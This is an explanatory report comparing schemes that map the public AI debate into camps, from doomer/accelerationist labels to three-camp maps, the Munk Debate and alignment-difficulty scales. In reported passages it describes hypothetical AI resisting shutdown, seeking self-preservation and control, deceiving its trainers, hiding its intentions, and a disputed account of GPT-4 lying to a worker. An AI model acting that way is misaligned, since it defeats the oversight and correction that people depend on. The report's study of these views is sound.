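# Maps of the AI Debate with More Than Two Sides

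## The two-sided labels and what a map has to do

The public debate about artificial intelligence (AI) concerns how capable AI systems will become, what good and harm they will do, and what governments, companies and researchers should do about them. Since 2023, journalists and participants have often described it as a contest between "doomers" and "accelerationists". In this usage, doomers think that advanced AI could wipe out humanity or permanently take control away from it, while accelerationists think that AI will bring enormous benefits and that the main danger is slowing it down. Other writers have objected that two names cannot cover the range of opinion, and have drawn maps instead. In this report, a map is any scheme that places people or positions in the debate relative to each other, such as a list of camps, a chart, a questionnaire or a probability tree.

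"Doomer" began as internet slang for someone fatalistic about the world's problems, and accelerationists often use it as an insult. Many accelerationists, by contrast, chose their own label. It comes from effective accelerationism, or "e/acc", an online movement whose message The Independent summarized as an instruction to speed up. The movement's name plays on effective altruism, a philosophy of doing the most good one can. Many effective altruists had come to see advanced AI as a leading threat.

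### Two pairs of labels

The labels spread as three events unfolded in 2023. On 22 March, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter calling on AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest language model, for at least six months. More than 30,000 people had signed by September, according to the institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023). A one-sentence statement on the risk of human extinction from AI followed on 30 May. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) listed among its signers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the field's most honored scientists. On 17 November, OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within days.

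In April 2023, "doomer" still had a narrow meaning. ITPro Today's guide *Doomsday to Utopia* (2023) lists four factions: AI safety, believers in artificial general intelligence (AI as capable as a human), AI doomers and AI ethicists. It uses "doomers" only for people who had concluded that a sufficiently powerful AI will kill everyone. Their leading voice was Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught theorist who wanted AI development shut down worldwide. The guide lists people working to make AI safe separately, and it calls no faction "accelerationist".

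The OpenAI crisis reduced this debate to a pair of labels. Two days after the firing, Lichtenberg (2023), in *Billionaire ‘techno-optimist’ Marc Andreessen is tweeting up a storm about Sam Altman*, set an "accelerationist" camp against the "doomers" and named Elon Musk as the doomers' leader. *The Sam Altman drama points to a deeper split* (2023) used the variant "doomers and boomers" the same day. Both articles described the board's reasons as unclear, so the pair became the standard explanation before anyone outside the boardroom knew why the firing had happened. The pairing has lasted. eNCA's *Doomers and boosters* (2026), a guide from the news agency AFP, lists both Yudkowsky and Dario Amodei as doomers, although Amodei runs Anthropic, which builds some of the most advanced AI. Eleven days later, McQue (2026), in *The AI safety debate is confusing*, presented the same debate as one among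 many voices rather than two sides.

Another pair of labels, AI ethics and AI safety, was in use all along. When the pause letter appeared, some of the sharpest replies came from people who were also alarmed about AI. Axios' *AI's great "pause" debate* (2023) reported that the letter had divided AI's critics from one another as well as boosters from skeptics. The linguist Emily Bender called the letter "dripping with #AIHype". DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, named for a well-known paper on the dangers of large language models, answered that the harms of AI are "real and present" and come from the people and corporations who deploy it.

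Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, describes the difference between the two research communities as mostly one of emphasis. AI safety concentrates on what happens once AI is powerful enough to rival humanity for control, while AI ethics concentrates on problems with today's technology, such as bias, deepfakes, privacy, intellectual property and energy use. The names are also disputed. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, point out that reserving "safety" for extinction implies that a biased policing system is not a safety issue for the people it singles out, and that concern for future generations is itself an ethical position. They regard the whole division as a false binary. Some writers prefer "near-term" and "long-term", but Häggström would drop those words too, because many experts now expect the supposedly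 long-term event within a decade.

Readers who see the phrase "both sides of the AI debate" have to find out whether it means doomers and accelerationists or ethics and safety. Bender doesn't fit naturally with either doomers or accelerationists, since she thinks the doomers overrate the technology and she doesn't want to speed it up. Marc Andreessen, the venture capitalist who is the best-known accelerationist, fits in neither the ethics nor the safety camp. Each pair of labels leaves out a side that the other includes.

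### What a person predicts, values and wants

The deeper problem with labels of this kind is that each one combines three separate things: what a person predicts, what they value, and what they want done. Adding a third label would not fix this.

A timeline is a person's estimate of when AI of a stated level of ability will exist. A risk estimate, which people in the field call p(doom), is the person's probability that AI will cause a catastrophe such as human extinction or permanent loss of control. Two people can give the same probability with different causes in mind. One cause is misuse, which is people using AI to do harm, for instance to design a chemical weapon. Another is misalignment, which is an AI system pursuing aims its makers did not intend, such as resisting being switched off. Axios described the warning behind the pause letter as covering both, "either through human malice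 or engineering error". Present harms are the damage AI already does, such as biased decisions, lost work, surveillance and disinformation. One person can worry about all of these. In the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the letter's organizers called discrimination, misinformation and damage to labor "deeply concerning" and denied that anyone had to choose between these concerns.

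Two invented people, Vera and Tomas, each put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 10%. ITPro Today cites a 2022 survey in which machine learning researchers gave the same figure as their median probability that human inability to control AI could end humanity. Vera expects AI to outdo experts at nearly all intellectual work in 3 years, while Tomas expects this in 40. By Vera's estimate, a one-year pause in AI development would increase the time left to prepare by a third, from 3 years to 4, so she wants it immediately. By Tomas's estimate, it would increase that time by 2.5%, from 40 years to 41, and delay useful medicines and tools by a year. He also thinks engineers will learn to control dangerous machines by building many harmless ones first, so he wants development to go faster. Sorting people by risk estimate makes both of them doomers, but sorting by policy makes Vera a doomer and Tomas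 an accelerationist.

Values can also put people on opposite sides when they agree on every prediction about AI. Suppose Vera has a brother, Paul, who shares her timeline and her 10% estimate of the risk. They agree that a one-year pause would cut the risk by half a percentage point, and that advanced AI would prevent most of the roughly 60 million deaths that occur each year. Paul counts only people now alive. Half a percent of 8 billion is 40 million, so he calculates that the pause would save 40 million lives in expectation but may lead to more deaths than that by delaying AI. He opposes it. Vera also counts the generations who would never be born after an extinction, so she calculates that the pause would do far more good than harm.

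In September 2026 a researcher at Anthropic resigned, accusing the leading laboratories of "gambling with our lives". According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), the company's head of alignment science, who stayed, agreed that AI could kill humanity and put the odds of that happening within ten years above 10%. Altman and Amodei both signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, which calls for treating the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and both went on running companies that build ever stronger systems. The statement doesn't mention policy, which helps explain how so many people could sign it.

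The same thing happens among people who reject the risk. Meyer (2023), in *The A.I. safety debate isn’t just polarized*, compared Andreessen with Meredith Whittaker, president of the foundation behind the messaging app Signal. Neither believed in the extinction scenario, and both suspected that people who talked about it had self-serving motives. Whittaker saw AI as the latest stage of Big Tech's assault on people's rights and could not name a good use for it that didn't require structural change. Andreessen wanted everyone to build it as fast as possible.

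Bristow and colleagues find that ethics and safety researchers differ over both probability and values. Safety researchers think that AI systems beyond human control will eventually be possible, while ethics researchers think the chance is negligible for the foreseeable future. Safety researchers also lean towards protecting the greatest number of people, including future people, while ethics researchers give priority to those who already carry the heaviest burdens. Evidence might settle the disagreement about probability, but the one about values would remain.

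### Kinds of map

Two more invented people show how maps differ. Ines thinks extinction by AI is almost impossible but wants strict rules for AI in hiring and policing. Carl, an investor, agrees with her about extinction but wants fewer rules of every kind.

| | Timeline | Risk estimate | Wants now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vera | 3 years | 10% | More restraint |
| Tomas | 40 years | 10% | Less restraint |
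| Ines | No view | Under 1% | More restraint |
| Carl | 10 years | Under 1% | Less restraint |

An axis is one question on which views can range between two ends. A map with a single axis is a spectrum chart. If the axis is the risk estimate, Vera and Tomas are at one end and Ines and Carl at the other. If the axis is restraint, Vera is with Ines and Tomas is with Carl. Both charts are accurate, but a reader who saw only the risk chart would misjudge who might sign a petition together, and a reader who saw only the restraint chart would misjudge who might bet against whom.

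A quadrant map uses two axes to divide the space into four fields. With risk on one axis and restraint on the other, each of the four people gets a separate field. ForkLog took a small step in this direction when it sorted accelerationists, "decels" (people who want to decelerate) and doomers by speed of development and degree of worry. The result depends on where the mapmaker draws the dividing lines. Vera and Ines fall into different fields if the line between low and high risk is at 5%, but they share one if it is at 20%, although Vera fears human extinction and Ines finds the idea silly.

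A camp is a named group of people said to share a position. Someone listing camps starts with the names and then looks for members. To find clusters, a researcher might put forty questions to our four people and a thousand others, use a program to group those whose answers are most alike, and only then name the groups. Vera and Ines might land in the same cluster because they distrust AI companies equally, which neither axis above measures. Clusters still depend on the researcher's choices, since the program can only separate people by their answers to the questions they were asked.

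### Four questions for every map

A map of the AI debate can place people, positions or groups, and the faction guides of spring 2023 look alike but differ in which they place. Semafor's *The AI factions of Silicon Valley* (2023) has factions in its title but lists five worries that one person could hold together: killer robots, job loss, bias, privacy and national security. ITPro Today lists groups, with their leaders and donors, which makes a person who belongs to two of them hard to place, though it does describe the groups as "fairly fluid". A map of positions can be accurate even if every attempt to place a particular person on it fails.

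It also matters who drew the map. Ethan Zuckerman, writing in Prospect in January 2024, described how Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" condemns people who worry about "tech ethics", "trust and safety" and "risk management" together with everyone else who would slow AI down. Andreessen thus treats ethics and safety researchers as one enemy, whatever they think of each other. Journalists have different habits because they need recognizable people and a conflict that fits in a headline.

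Few mapmakers tell readers where they stand on their own maps, and those who claim to stand nowhere usually turn out to be in the middle, in the group with the most flattering name. Häggström writes that his intellectual contributions lie mostly on the AI safety side and that he strongly favors an alliance of ethics and safety against accelerationism, so readers can take that into account when he describes the ethics researchers' arguments as weak. Semafor's two reporters printed their own opinions beneath their list. One warned that halting AI would mean halting technological progress, and the other that wealthy effective altruists had dominated the conversation.

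The hardest question is what could show the map to be wrong. A list of camps fails if the members of a camp do not share the position in its name. By that test, Musk fits poorly among the doomers, since he signed the pause letter while reportedly preparing to launch his own AI laboratory. A reader should be able to use two people's positions on a spectrum chart to guess whether they will agree on matters the chart leaves out. If those guesses are no better than chance, the axis is a poor one. The two questions on a quadrant map have to divide people differently in practice. If everyone with a high risk estimate wanted more restraint, Tomas's quadrant would be empty and one axis would be enough. A cluster should appear again when someone else asks different people similar questions.

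## Maps with three sides

The smallest change to a two-sided label is to add a third camp. At least four mapmakers did so between 2023 and 2026, but their camps differ, so their agreement on the number is weak evidence that the debate has three sides. One map leaves out people who want AI to go faster, and another leaves out people whose main concern is present harms. Only the camp that fears human extinction is on all four.

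### Long's doomers, boosters and realists

Adam David Long argued that the AI debate has three sides on LessWrong, a forum whose readers had been discussing the risk of extinction from AI for years. In *The "public debate" about AI is confusing for the general public* (2023), he contrasted it with the debates over abortion, gun control and immigration, which the public can follow because they have roughly two sides. In the AI debate, people hear two experts agree that AI poses serious risks and then watch them attack each other. One expert compares worrying about bias to arguing over first-class and third-class passengers on a ship heading for an iceberg. The other calls the iceberg science fiction and a distraction from systems that wrongly deny people loans or jobs. Long thought the public gave up at this point.

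He proposed sorting experts by what worries them most. "Doomers" worry most that AI will end the world, and he listed Yudkowsky, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. "Boosters" worry most that moral panic and overregulation will stop AI from saving the world. His examples included Andreessen, the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist. "Realists", whom he also called pragmatists, worry most about what powerful people will do to everyone else with AI. Timnit Gebru and Kate Crawford, two well-known critics of the industry, worry about the people who run large technology companies, while the commentators Klon Kitchen and Michael Lind worry about America's foreign enemies, above all China.

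Long then claimed that on almost every important issue, two of these camps unite against the third. Doomers and realists agree that AI poses serious risks and that boosters play them down. Realists and boosters agree that existential risk should not be a big worry now and that doomers do harm by dwelling on it. Boosters and doomers agree that AI is advancing extremely fast, that something like artificial general intelligence (AGI) could arrive within a few years, and that realists refuse to see this.

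Three camps that disagree on a yes-or-no question must split two against one, so that part of the claim is arithmetic. The claim that each camp sometimes stands alone is more interesting, because it can't be true if the camps sit on a single line, in any order, and each question cuts the line at one point. The middle camp may side with either neighbor, but the two end camps will never join against it. If Long is right about all three pairings, his camps need more than one axis.

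This argument depends on boosters and doomers siding together against realists, since the other two pairings would fit on a line with realists in the middle. Long gave two examples. He imagined a debate on whether something like AGI was likely within five years, in which boosters and doomers would argue yes and realists no. He also guessed how each camp would answer if asked whether the European Union's AI Act, then still a draft, was a good start. Realists would say yes, because it at least began to deal with problems such as invasion of privacy. Boosters would say no because it would stifle innovation, and doomers would say no because it ignored the main risk.

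The AI Act example gives little support for a second axis. Boosters would reject the law as too strict, and doomers would reject it as too weak or beside the point, so a single axis of strictness would still put them at opposite ends with realists between them. The case for a second axis therefore depends on the question about AGI, and LeCun, one of Long's own boosters, complicates that case. A reader pointed out that LeCun had called language models an off-ramp on the road to AI and had said that no machine was yet as smart as a cat. The reader doubted that boosters in general expected AGI within five years.

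### The Munk Debate

Long's main example was a public debate in Toronto on 22 June 2023, six weeks before his post. The Munk Debates, a series that polls its audience before and after each event, set the motion "AI research and development poses an existential threat". Tegmark and Yoshua Bengio argued for it, and LeCun and Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, argued against it. Griffiths (2023), who chaired the debate, interviewed all four beforehand. He took "existential" to mean either the end of human civilization or a setback from which it could never recover.

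Tegmark described three ways AI could wipe people out. An AI system could relentlessly pursue a goal that doesn't match ours, much as humans have destroyed species by cutting down forests for money. A person who wanted to kill as many people as possible could order an obedient superintelligence to do it. Or people could lose out in competition with AI. Companies with AI chief executives would beat companies without them, the same would happen with armies and governments, and humans would end up neither needed nor in control.

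Bengio argued that once AI smarter than humans is widely available, someone with bad intentions or a poor understanding of it will almost certainly give it instructions that lead to catastrophe. He added that a machine with nearly any goal has a reason to preserve itself and control its surroundings, since it can't achieve the goal otherwise. He did not know whether such machines were three years away or thirty, but thought work on protection had to start either way.

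LeCun saw AI safety as an engineering problem. He said that asking how to make human-level AI safe was like asking for safe turbojets in 1930, because nobody had yet invented the design. Engineers would build weaker systems first, in a sandbox where they could switch them off, and make them smarter step by step. He denied that intelligence brings a wish to dominate. He argued that humans have that wish because they evolved in hierarchies, like baboons and chimpanzees, while orangutans live without it. He accepted that the language models of 2023 were "intrinsically unsafe", but he didn't believe that making them larger would lead to human-level intelligence. He bet that better designs would replace them within five years.

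Mitchell argued that the systems had no desires of their own and had learned from text, without the experience a baby gets by acting on the world. As an example of exaggerated reporting, she cited a New York Times report that GPT-4 had hired a human worker to solve a CAPTCHA (a test meant to keep software out of websites) and lied to the worker. She found that a person had prompted the model towards the idea and had typed everything in. AI could spread disinformation, magnify bias and perhaps disrupt economies, she said, but none of these harms was existential, and society's institutions had layers of protection against a sudden shock.

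Long wrote that both speakers on the "no" side were strong, but that he had trouble fitting their arguments together until he saw LeCun as a booster and Mitchell as a realist. The interviews support this reading. LeCun expected that engineers would eventually build machines with superhuman intelligence and make them subservient. Mitchell saw no evidence that AI would soon be able to replace people in every part of life, and thought talk of its power to destroy humanity was "great marketing".

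His description of the other team as all doomer is less accurate. Bengio worried mainly about people misusing AI, and LeCun remarked that Bengio cared about more immediate threats than a machine taking over the world. When Griffiths asked Mitchell which opposing argument she found most credible, she named the risk of bad actors using AI to do harm, although she doubted that AI would give them a uniquely powerful weapon. She and Bengio were therefore closer on this point than their places on opposing teams suggested.

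Before the debate, 67% of the audience supported the motion, 33% opposed it, and 92% said they might change their minds. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) reports a 3-point swing against the motion, which made LeCun and Mitchell the winners even though about 64% still disagreed with them. Global Nerdy's *The Munk Debate on AI R&D* reports a 4-point swing. The difference hardly matters, because the online ballot failed and the organizers collected the second vote by email, so the two votes may not have come from the same people.

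A notice from Munk Debates (2023) reported that only 3% of the audience had changed their opinions, but that figure was the net swing, which doesn't show how many people switched. If one in ten people on each side had switched, the "yes" side would have lost 6.7 points and gained 3.3, for a net loss of 3.4, close to the reported figure. The swing is therefore poor evidence that one team argued better. The ballot also had only two options, so it counted people whom LeCun had convinced that AI would be safe together with people whom Mitchell had convinced that it would be weak.

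### The replies to Long

The longest objection came from a reader who doubted that people's views cluster so neatly and proposed separate axes for how dangerous existential risk is and how much to worry about AI and power. Bengio worries about both. Yudkowsky is extremely worried about extinction but, in the reader's opinion, fairly relaxed about power. Long's scheme puts both men among the doomers. Another reader defended Yudkowsky, saying that he would probably worry about power as much as anyone if AI posed no threat of extinction, and that his fear of extinction was hiding this concern. The first reader then conceded that Yudkowsky might be a poor example, but still thought him more relaxed than Mitchell about misinformation and the dominance of big technology companies.

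Both readers may be right, because Long's method records only what someone is "most worried about", and two people with the same first worry can have very different second ones. Knowing the first worry is enough to predict what someone will say about extinction, but it doesn't help much in predicting what they will say about a bill on facial recognition.

The same reader pointed out that Long's map had no place for lab heads such as Altman, Amodei and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis, who both warn about AI and build it. The reader summarized their position as saying that AI is risky but will save us all "if we get it right", and thought that Altman and Yudkowsky disagreed mainly about how hard that is. Long agreed that he needed to think more about this group. He suggested that there might be two kinds of booster, those like Andreessen and LeCun who think the danger is unlikely, and those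 like Altman who think it is real but solvable.

Long's test counts against that suggestion. In the same exchange, he asked who would support spending vastly more on preventing misalignment. He guessed that Altman and Yudkowsky would say yes and that Andreessen and LeCun would say no. If he is right, Altman agrees with the doomers on the question that matters most to them, and calling him a booster hides this. Long wondered whether he needed a two-by-two matrix instead, and readers proposed charts with two axes.

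Other readers disliked "realist", since it implies that everyone else is unrealistic. One suggested "mundane-ist", for people who think the dangers of AI are basically those of any new technology. Long replied that "realist" and "pragmatist" were the least bad names he had found. He wanted one short word that conveyed concern about near-term harms and that nobody would mind being called. He had also tried and dropped an acronym, SAFEr, for "Skeptical, Accountable, Fair, Ethical".

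More generally, Long said he had meant the scheme for explaining the basics to friends and family, which favored fewer groups. He also said he should have distinguished more clearly between positions and people. Since the debate, he had learned that Mitchell accepted existential risk as a possibility but ranked it below other problems. When a friend who read an early draft asked which box Long himself was in, he realized he didn't know: "it depends on which day you ask me!" The scheme survives most of the objections as a map of positions, but Long introduced each camp with a list of names, and many of the objections are about those names.

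### Schneier and Sanders's factions

One reader objected to Long's realists for a different reason. The reader argued that rivalry between the United States and China will affect how the race to build advanced AI turns out, so people who care about extinction have to understand it. Long had made that subject look like the opposite of AI safety by grouping it with Gebru and Mitchell. Gebru and Kitchen are also an odd pair, because a critic of large American technology companies and someone who fears China's technology will often want opposite things from the US government.

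The following month, Bruce Schneier, a security technologist, and Nathan Sanders, a data scientist, separated these two kinds of realist in a newspaper essay, *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* (2023). They proposed that readers infer people's motives from their vocabulary. Those who speak of "safety" are the doomsayers, including Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and some very rich backers. Those who speak of "ethics" or "integrity" are the reformers, who point to racist policing software, hiring systems that mark down women's résumés, and the low-paid contractors in Kenya who did traumatic work for OpenAI. The names of their organizations follow the pattern, such as Joy Buolamwini's Algorithmic Justice League. The warriors speak of security and competitiveness. Some of them warn of terrorists with new weapons, and others of losing an arms race with China.

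Schneier and Sanders listed four vocabularies, counting "economics" separately, but drew only three factions. As a result, their map has no boosters. Hoffman, whom Long had listed as a booster, appears in their section on warriors. They quoted him as wanting to accelerate technology rather than slow it down, and presented this as the view of an investor resisting regulation. Someone who believes that AI will cure diseases, and has no money in it and no interest in China, would be hard to place on their map.

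They also classified people by their interests, which sometimes gave a different result from classifying them by vocabulary. Altman had signed the statement on extinction four months earlier, so his vocabulary would place him with the doomsayers. Schneier and Sanders put him with the warriors, next to Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, because both men were asking for rules that they said would protect the public from criminals and terrorists. Such rules would be expensive to follow, so they would tend to protect the leading companies from start-ups. It is reasonable to suspect that the two men wanted that protection, but this is an inference about motive, and someone sincerely worried about the public could ask for the same rules.

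The evidence about the doomsayers' motives is thinner. Schneier and Sanders wrote that Elon Musk "reportedly" wants the most intelligent people to have more children, and that it is "widely believed" that Jaan Tallinn, a wealthy funder of AI safety research, has been dismissive about climate change. Neither claim bears on whether AI is dangerous. Their better argument came from the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who expects existential dangers to develop gradually enough for people to notice them and change course. This is a central disagreement with the extinction camp, many of whom think a sufficiently capable system would hide its intentions until it was too late to act.

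According to the essay's title, all three factions crave power, but its authors don't make that charge against the reformers. They openly agree with this group and attribute its members' motives to the experience of being "on the wrong end of algorithmic oppression". In keeping with this sympathy, they propose stronger limits on corporate power, more transparency, and a publicly run AI project to compete with private companies.

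### Three manifestos on four dimensions

Neither Long nor Schneier and Sanders said how they had chosen their examples. Oldenburg and Papyshev described their method in *The Stories We Govern By* (2025), a paper for an academic conference on AI, ethics and society. They studied sociotechnical imaginaries, a term scholars of science and technology use for visions of a desirable future that a group shares and tries to bring about through technology. They chose three groups that differ in what they consider the main risk: existential-risk proponents, accelerationists, and critical AI scholars, who concentrate on present harms. For each group they analyzed one manifesto-style text.

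The text for existential risk was *The Problem* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded. For accelerationism, which has few formal organizations, they used Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023). For critical scholarship, they used the research philosophy published in 2022 by the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which Gebru founded. They then analyzed each text using the same questions, grouped under four headings.

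| | MIRI | Andreessen | DAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision of the future | Superintelligent AI disempowers or kills everyone unless governments halt or strictly control its development | Growth and abundance without limit | Technology serves marginalized communities, which can refuse harmful systems |
| Social order and values | Whoever builds it gains power briefly, then all of humanity loses; survival comes first | Entrepreneurs drive progress and markets spread the gains; ambition and risk-taking come first | Communities help lead research and get paid for it; care and fairness come first |
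| Role of science and technology | AI takes over research and leaves humans behind | Technology can solve any material problem | Technology is political, and sometimes people should not build it |
| Room for human choice | A short time in which to agree on a worldwide "off switch" | Free markets, with regulators out of the way | Grassroots action and a redistribution of power |

The differences in the table are large, but Oldenburg and Papyshev were more struck by a similarity. They concluded that all three texts treat the future as fixed unless people carry out the one intervention the author recommends. They call this determinism and think it is bad for policy because it leaves governments to choose between extremes. MIRI's choice is between extinction and a global halt, Andreessen's is between stagnation and free markets, and DAIR's is between entrenched inequality and a radical change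 in who holds power.

"Determinism" is probably the wrong word. A driver who says that the car will hit the wall unless someone brakes believes that braking works. MIRI's call for an off switch makes sense only if people can still use one, and Oldenburg and Papyshev acknowledge that DAIR explicitly rejects deterministic accounts of technology. Under their definition, nearly every serious warning would count as deterministic. Their narrower observation that each of the three authors describes the present as a turning point with very few ways through it is more useful.

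The choice of texts also limits what the comparison can show. Three texts cannot establish that the debate has three sides, because Oldenburg and Papyshev chose the groups before they started reading. Researchers who looked for groups in posts on X found five. The texts also differ in subject, since MIRI wrote about one technology, Andreessen about technology in general, and DAIR mostly about how to do research fairly. MIRI is also at the most pessimistic end of its camp. A text by Bengio, who told Griffiths he was trying to be neither an optimist nor a pessimist, might have made the camp look much less fatalistic.

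Oldenburg and Papyshev describe their work as a snapshot rather than a full account of positions on AI. They see traces of the three narratives in government policy, for example in a 2025 American executive order that treats AI as a race for global leadership, but they say they cannot tell how the ideas reached the officials. They prefer a fourth position, which they call pragmatism, in which governments record the harms that AI actually causes, try out policies on a small scale and revise them. They answer the objection, that nobody can learn from a catastrophe that leaves no second chance, by noting that most AI failures so far have been visible and correctable. MIRI argues, however, that this would not be true of superintelligent AI, and Oldenburg and Papyshev leave that question open.

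### Doctrines sorted by forecast

*The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2026) compares experts' predictions rather than their values or vocabulary. Its doctrines differ on whether AI will soon become so powerful that it overturns the world's economic and political order and, if it does, whether its makers will be able to control it.

People who answer yes to both hold what the paper calls the dominance doctrine. On this view, if AI systems take over most of the work of improving AI, the speed of progress will depend on how good the best systems are. Whoever has the best ones will then improve fastest, and a small lead will keep growing. The leader could use its systems to design new weapons, such as swarms of coordinated drones, cyberattacks that stop an enemy from retaliating, or defenses that make nuclear deterrence useless. It could eventually disarm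 every rival with little harm to itself and stop them from building AI of their own. The doctrine's best-known proponent is Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher.

Proponents of the extinction doctrine also forecast rapid progress, but they don't expect anyone to keep control. They think companies will build superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses the best human minds in every field, before solving the alignment problem. Such a system could outmaneuver any attempt to restrain it, or people could gradually hand over power because they came to depend on it. Almost any goal requires energy and computing equipment, so a system beyond human control would eventually divert resources that people need to live.

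Those who answer no to the question about upheaval hold the replacement doctrine. They expect AI to take over some, most or perhaps nearly all human work, but they expect separate countries, a recognizable economy and the human species to survive. Amadori and colleagues admit that this is the most mixed of the three groups. Some members expect a smooth transition with new jobs, and others expect mass unemployment. The doctrine also covers deepfakes in court, addictive AI companions and decisions for which nobody is accountable.

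The map differs most from the others in its replacement doctrine. That group includes both Andreessen, Long's typical booster, and Gary Marcus, one of Long's realists, whom the paper cites for doubts that larger models will lead to AGI. The map sorts people by forecast, and neither man expects extinction or world conquest. It has no camp for AI ethics. The paper cites none of the reformers Schneier and Sanders name, and it treats the harms that concern them as side effects of automation.

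The laboratory leaders are hard to classify here too. Amadori and colleagues place Altman and Amodei in the replacement doctrine because of essays in which both imagined AI doing most jobs while countries and markets carried on. Yet both men expect dramatic progress within a few years, unlike most of the people they are grouped with. The paper also cites Amodei in its accounts of the other two doctrines, using his writings on export controls for dominance and his estimate of a 10–25% chance of catastrophe, which includes deliberate misuse, for extinction. Part of the problem is that the scheme has no doctrine for someone who expects controllable superintelligence but doesn't expect any one country to win.

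The authors say Aschenbrenner, Yudkowsky and LeCun each fit neatly into one camp, but concede that many experts don't. Someone in the dominance camp may also think catastrophe is quite likely, and many who fear extinction accept that great powers will race. They think racing increases the danger because racers cut corners on safety. Amadori and Miotti work at ControlAI, which campaigns against the development of superintelligence, and Behrens and Alfour work at Conjecture, an AI safety company. The four don't place themselves on their map, but they presumably hold the extinction doctrine.

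Events can test this map in a way they can't test the others, because people could observe whether one country gains the power to disarm all the rest, but nobody will ever observe whether the reformers were right to care most about fairness. The map also has a use that Long's lacks, because governments, like individuals, can hold a doctrine. Amadori and colleagues warn that a state that believed in dominance might take extreme measures to stop a rival's AI program, and that a rival that believed in replacement would see those measures as an unprovoked attack on an ordinary industry.

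### Which camps match

Four camps recur across the four maps, but no map shows all four separately. Long's scheme is nearly the same as Oldenburg and Papyshev's, except that Long's realists include the people who worry about China. The other matches are looser. Schneier and Sanders's warriors may just want a bigger defense budget, while believers in dominance expect superintelligence to end the military balance altogether. Most boosters fit the replacement doctrine, but so do people who dread the unemployment they forecast.

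| Main concern or expectation | Long | Schneier and Sanders | Oldenburg and Papyshev | Amadori and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control or extinction | Doomers | Doomsayers | Existential-risk proponents | Extinction |
| Present harms and unfairness | Realists such as Gebru and Crawford | Reformers | Critical AI scholars | No camp; some of the harms appear under replacement |
| Missing the benefits of AI | Boosters | No camp; Hoffman appears among the warriors | Accelerationists | No separate camp; Andreessen and LeCun are in replacement |
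| Rivalry between countries | Realists such as Kitchen and Lind | Warriors | No camp | Dominance |

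## Spectrum charts and quadrant maps

Unlike a list of camps, a chart shows how far apart the camps are and which are neighbors, because everyone on it has a position. But the mapmaker has to decide what distance measures.

### Views on a single line

Adam Thierer, a policy analyst at the R Street Institute and a longtime critic of precautionary rules for technology, arranged opinion about AI on a line from optimists through skeptics and realists to absolutists. He also drew a version in which the line bends into a horseshoe, so that its ends nearly touch. Bending the line this way amounts to claiming that people at opposite ends share something that people in the middle lack.

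From the New World's *the ai trident* places the most committed accelerationists close to the most committed doomers, on the grounds that both believe AI has spiritual significance. The essay puts Hinton on this "eschatological" side, among people who think AI bears on the end of the world, and LeCun on the secular side. Hinton might well object to "spiritual", since someone can expect machines to surpass people without holding any religious view about it. A plainer version of the idea is that both groups expect AI to become enormously powerful.

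The newsletter Slow Boring argues that most people who reject the doomers' warnings aren't optimists. They doubt that AI will amount to much, and some expect an "AI bubble" to burst. A line from fear to hope puts these people at the hopeful end although they aren't hopeful. The horseshoe represents them better because it has two axes, though one is unlabeled. Left to right shows whether someone expects good or harm, and height shows how much change they expect AI to cause.

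A single line works best when it shows the range of answers to one well-defined question. *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* (Martin, 2023) charts how hard it might be to align advanced AI with its makers' aims. Each level corresponds to a technique that would be enough if the problem were that hard. In the paper's table, green marks the easy levels, where the main dangers are reckless developers, misuse and institutions that bungle technically easy problems. Orange and red mark levels at which researchers must solve increasingly hard technical problems. Black means alignment is probably impossible in practice.

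A follow-up, *How difficult is AI Alignment?*, explains why the upper levels involve more than extra work. At those levels, an AI system may behave well to deceive the people training it, which makes it harder to check whether a technique has succeeded. Alignment research also has less and less in common with the ordinary research that makes AI more capable, so companies can't count on getting it as a by-product.

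Some participants use the colors to separate three groups. Green marks "dismissers", who think the risk of extinction should play no part in policy. Orange and red mark "worriers", who take the risk seriously for many different reasons. Black marks "doomers", who think catastrophe is almost certain and often put its probability above 95%.

The fit is fairly good for doomers, though some are pessimistic mainly because they expect dangerous AI so soon, and they might think researchers could solve the problem given fifty years. The fit is worse for dismissers. Some think dangerous AI is far away or will arrive gradually enough for society to adjust. Others think the proposed remedies would do more damage than the problem, and a few wouldn't mind if AI replaced humanity. Only the dismissers who think alignment is easy, such as LeCun, belong in green on a scale that measures alignment difficulty.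 Someone who expects no dangerous AI before 2150 could think alignment impossible and still dismiss the risk today. Worriers are a loose group too, with risk estimates from under 0.1% to over 90%.

Martin later decided that another writer's two-dimensional version was better. He realized that his own scale had followed a diagonal of that chart, from GPT-4 to a "sovereign" AI acting on its own authority. Keeping a chatbot polite is a different task from keeping such a sovereign benevolent, so two people may disagree about how hard alignment is only because they have different systems in mind.

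### Two axes

Many quadrant maps of the AI debate imitate The Political Compass, a website that places people on two axes by their answers to 62 propositions. One axis runs from left to right on economics, and the other from authoritarian to libertarian on social questions. The AI versions are older than the labels of 2023. The *Rob Bensinger* entry in an archive of Scott Alexander's newsletter Astral Codex Ten quotes a July 2022 remark that several "AI political compasses" were going around. Alexander liked the one by Bensinger, who works at MIRI, best.

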